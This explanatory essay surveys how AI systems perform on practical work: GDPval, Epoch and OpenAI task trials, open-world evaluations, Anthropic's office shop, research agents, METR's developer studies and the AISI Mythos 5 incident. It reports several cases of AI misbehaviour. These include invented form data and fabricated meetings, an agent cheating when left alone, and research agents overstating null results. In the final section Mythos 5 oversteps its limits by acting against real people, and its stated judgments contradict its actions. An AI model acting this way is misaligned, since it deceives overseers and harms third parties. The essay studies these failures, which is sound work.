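Human review is slow, and this affects how much an AI system is worth to an employer. GPT-5 finished a typical GDPval task about 90 times as fast as a professional, who needed 404 minutes. But a professional then had to spend about 109 minutes checking the result. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the professional keeps the AI product if it is better than a human one, which happened 39% of the time, and otherwise does the whole task again. The average time is then

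4.5 + 109 + .61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The professional saves about 44 minutes, or 11%. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the same method took longer than doing the work without AI. The calculation understates the models' usefulness, since many of the losing products were usable or needed only small repairs. But it also leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that nobody catches.

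### Work from the testers' own offices

Two organisations have tested AI on their own work, which includes more of the context in which the work is done. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against lists of what good work should contain.

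A month later, a new round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models by Epoch's own index of capabilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. A model can score about two thirds and still miss that standard, because an editor would send back an article that contained only two thirds of what they asked for. A test that gives marks for each part can therefore make a system look much closer to doing a job than a test of whether the employer would accept the result.

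OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports on a much larger amount of work. Researchers at the company gave its agents many tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for watching for trouble while a model trains and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

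The trend is hard to interpret because the researchers chose which tasks to hand over. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if the researchers had learned by October which requests the agents handle well, and understates it if they had begun handing over harder tasks as the agents improved.

OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while the best public models reached 27 hours in METR's tests. The comparison is inexact because the models and the definitions of success differ. Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's longest horizons are for tasks with checkable answers, which need clear instructions, whereas a busy researcher may ask for something vague and assume that the agent knows how the team works.

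### Features of practical problems that are still missing

The table shows whether each test has the features that Sternberg and Wagner consider typical of practical problems, how long the work is, and whether other people are present. The entries for OpenAI's research tasks are partly guesses, because the company chose the tasks from everyday work rather than following a fixed design.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR's checkable tasks | OpenAI's research tasks |
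|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from real work | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Time for a person | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Seconds to days | 2 to 4 hours |
| Several acceptable answers | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Often |
| Missing information | In one experiment | No | Seldom | Probably |
| Other people | No | No | No | Perhaps a little |
| Finding the problem | No | No | No | Seldom |

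GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do well on the first three rows. A quote or an advertisement can be good in many ways, and people judge it as a whole. Such tasks improve on multiple-choice questions about common sense. METR's tasks are long, but most have the single standard of correctness that Sternberg and Wagner associate with academic problems.

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on communication between people or on a great deal of tacit knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, partly so that every system faces the same conditions. A client who answered questions would answer each system differently, so the scores would also depend on the client. But excluding these conversations makes the job harder in one way, because a freelancer can't ask what the client meant by "modern", and easier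 in another, because the freelancer doesn't have to notice misunderstandings.

Testers could fairly easily recreate the gaps in information found in real work, for example by removing the price list from an account manager's files and checking whether the system asks for it or invents the prices. Testing whether a system can find the problem in the first place is harder, because a test has to begin with some instruction.

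## AI systems observed in open settings

Since 2025, several groups have given AI systems goals as broad as "make a profit from this shop" and watched them for days or weeks as they dealt with real customers, websites and reviewers. The systems handled a great deal of routine work, and one got an app into Apple's App Store almost without help. They were much worse at changing a failing plan, even after somebody had pointed out the failure. These observations include much of what tests leave out, but many come from a single run, so a failure may be due to the tools, the instructions or bad luck rather than the model.

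### Open-world evaluations

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues give this kind of study a name and list five features that mark it out:

- The system works in a real setting with live users or services, not in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment).
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and its many steps depend on one another.
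- There are few tasks, so researchers can look closely at each.
- People may step in when the system meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under study.
- Researchers judge the system mainly by reading the record of what it did, not by calculating one score.

A study doesn't need all five. GDPval comes close when professionals grade the work, but the version graded by an AI model is much more like an ordinary benchmark.

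Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can either overstate or understate AI systems' ability. They can overstate it because a task clear enough for a computer to mark is also clear enough for a developer to train on, and because benchmarks leave out the complications of real work. They can understate it because an agent capable of the task may fail when a website requires proof that it is human. Benchmarks also run on small budgets. One of the projects in the survey cost about $20,000, which is too much to spend on each of several hundred test questions.

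Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most a system can do with enough money and a little help, since abilities that are rare and expensive now may soon be common. This is useful for a government that needs early warning, but an employer usually cares more about how the system performs on a typical attempt.

The survey covers ten projects from February 2025 to March 2026, including these five.

| Project | Achievement | Weakness |
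|---|---|---|
| Playing Pokémon Red | Won battles and advanced the story | Spent about 80 hours stuck on one level, though most children finish the game in about 25 |
| Agents with open goals, such as raising money for charity | Built word games and launched a newsletter | Made up facts, went round in circles and tried to send hundreds of unwanted emails |
| Writing a web browser in a week | Displayed simple websites | Far from good enough for ordinary use |
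| Writing a C compiler in two weeks | Compiled the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | At about 100,000 lines, repairs began to break other parts |
| Training a small AI model to work as a computer | Succeeded with human guidance | Cheated when left to work alone |

The compiler is a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would produce. The first complaint on the project's public list is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simple program that beginners write first. Both reactions were reasonable, because the experimenters had not made clear whether they were measuring persistence on a long task or the quality of the product.

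### Publishing an app

In their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The task tested the agent's handling of paperwork more than its programming, because a developer has to obtain security certificates, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and wait for a review that can take days. The agent had its own computer, an email account and an Apple developer account.

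The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them for a software crash or for steps that needed a human, such as the final approval. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could no longer find login details that the researchers had given it. The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for checking every few minutes whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without anyone suggesting it, the agent found a cheaper way to check, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

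The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, a failure that a simple pass mark would have hidden. It could have asked the researchers, as it did about the login details, but they had told it that they would judge it on how often it needed avoidable help. The fault could lie partly in that instruction, which may have encouraged the agent to make up a number. Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and visible formatting errors in the App Store picture.

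One success shows that the agent can publish an app, but not how reliably it can do so. An agent that succeeds in only one of twenty attempts on average has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first. Apple also raised no serious objections, so the trial did not show how the agent would have answered them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are hard to repeat because the internet keeps changing, and that a few runs can't reliably rank models. Researchers may also miss things in the records of these trials because they are so long.

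### A shop in an office

The best-known case is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and not let the balance fall below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the office messaging system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, stocked the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesalers.

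This is much closer to what Sternberg and Wagner call a practical problem than any of the work samples are. Nobody told Claudius which problems to solve, the customers reacted to what it did, and some tried to trick it.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers. It also took up an employee's suggestion to offer pre-orders, and it refused orders for harmful goods. But it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them at a loss.

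Some of these mistakes continued after people had pointed them out. A customer mentioned that the shop was charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, but Claudius kept the price. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

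On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It went back to normal after inventing a meeting in which someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. The set-up does not entirely excuse it, though Anthropic notes that Claudius had noticed some real deceptions, such as that its "emails" were going through the office messaging system.

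### Better models and better procedures

The shop did much better later in 2025. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Several things had changed:

- **The model.** Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- **The tools.** Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
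- **The procedures.** Before quoting a price or a delivery time, Claudius had to research both.
- **The colleagues.** A second agent made T-shirts and other branded goods, and a third acted as chief executive.

The chief executive was probably the least useful addition. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, which cost the shop even more than discounts. It and Claudius sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic points out that they shared many blind spots.

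Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes, but the evidence can't show how much of the improvement they caused. The changes overlapped, and customers had grown tired of asking for discounts. To separate the causes, someone would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, in similar shops over the same period.

Some individual faults are easier to explain. Claudius probably sold items at a loss because it couldn't see what they had cost, and Anthropic fixed that with a better stock list. In another case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. A stock list would not have helped here, and the model's training data probably included the law, which is popular trivia.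 Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It once accepted one person's unsupported claim about how a whole group had voted, and ended up announcing that an employee was the new chief executive.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to treat customers as a friend would. A checklist can compensate for this where someone has foreseen the danger. But an experienced shopkeeper learns a rule like the one about researching prices from losing money. Here people drew that lesson and wrote it down for the model, so some of the practical intelligence in the improved shop was theirs. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a proper shop, where it must also hire staff.

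### Research without a score

A later study tested more directly whether poor tools could explain Claude's problems in the shop. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for computing. It could not look up the answers because they were not yet public. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

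The agents did all the programming without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, found no effect and presented that as a discovery. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they were free to use it on further attempts.

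The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, although they needed to redesign the experiments. In Sternberg's terms, the metacomponent that evaluates results worked, at least with a reviewer's help, but did not lead to a new strategy.

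Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's software for it. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so a defect in the first set of tools is unlikely to explain them. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that would hardly explain marks this low. Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at such work, and stronger models have appeared since.

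Models did better than human experts in TasteVal, where they had a score to guide them. Here they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

### Programmers on familiar code

METR studied how much AI helps programmers who already know their projects well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

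Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Random assignment is a great advantage over watching one shop because it makes the tasks in the two groups similar on average and lets researchers calculate how much chance could have affected the result. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in task time was 2% to 39%, so a slowdown was likely but its size was very uncertain.

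Tacit knowledge may partly explain the slowdown. The programmers reported that the AI behaved like a newcomer to the project and made changes in the wrong places. One knew that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, but found it very hard to explain such things to the model. AI also seemed to slow people down more on kinds of task they knew well. The programmers were a bit like Scribner's dairy assemblers, whose knowledge of the warehouse let them beat better-educated stand-ins. But Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and regard their evidence about individual ones as speculative. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent some of the lost time checking and correcting its code.

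METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten programmers from the first study (95% confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). AI had probably become more useful, but by then many programmers did not want to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

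Keeping tasks that AI speeds up out of the study can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI would then reduce the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the programmer keeps three of those four tasks out of the study, the total falls only from 70 hours to 65, a measured saving of 7%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and is redesigning the study. A re-analysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a saving of about 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot.

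Counting the code people produce avoids this problem, but more code does not necessarily mean more work done. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though others at METR disagree. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, programmers with AI took longer to finish even though they wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, an increase that could be due to chance.

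### Stated judgment and conduct

Claudius agreed that its discounts made no sense but kept giving them. A more serious example of this gap occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was testing the computer-security skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm, but the institute treated the incident as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the testers had intended in nine of 43 runs.

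Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the situation in a simulation and separately questioned the model about what it was doing. Mythos 5 often went ahead in situations where it said, when questioned separately, that doing so would harm real people. While working on the task, it frequently reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, for reasons the researchers judged invalid.

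Cyber Daily reports that the testers had configured the tasks wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also assumed that they did not need to forbid such methods explicitly. This set-up helps explain why the model looked for another way to succeed, but not why its answers and actions differed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it persisted when the researchers varied the wording of the follow-up questions. Every model in the comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 showed it, including models from other companies.

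Mythos 5 would often have given the right answer on a situational judgment test that asked what it *should* do in this situation. People also do things they would condemn if asked.
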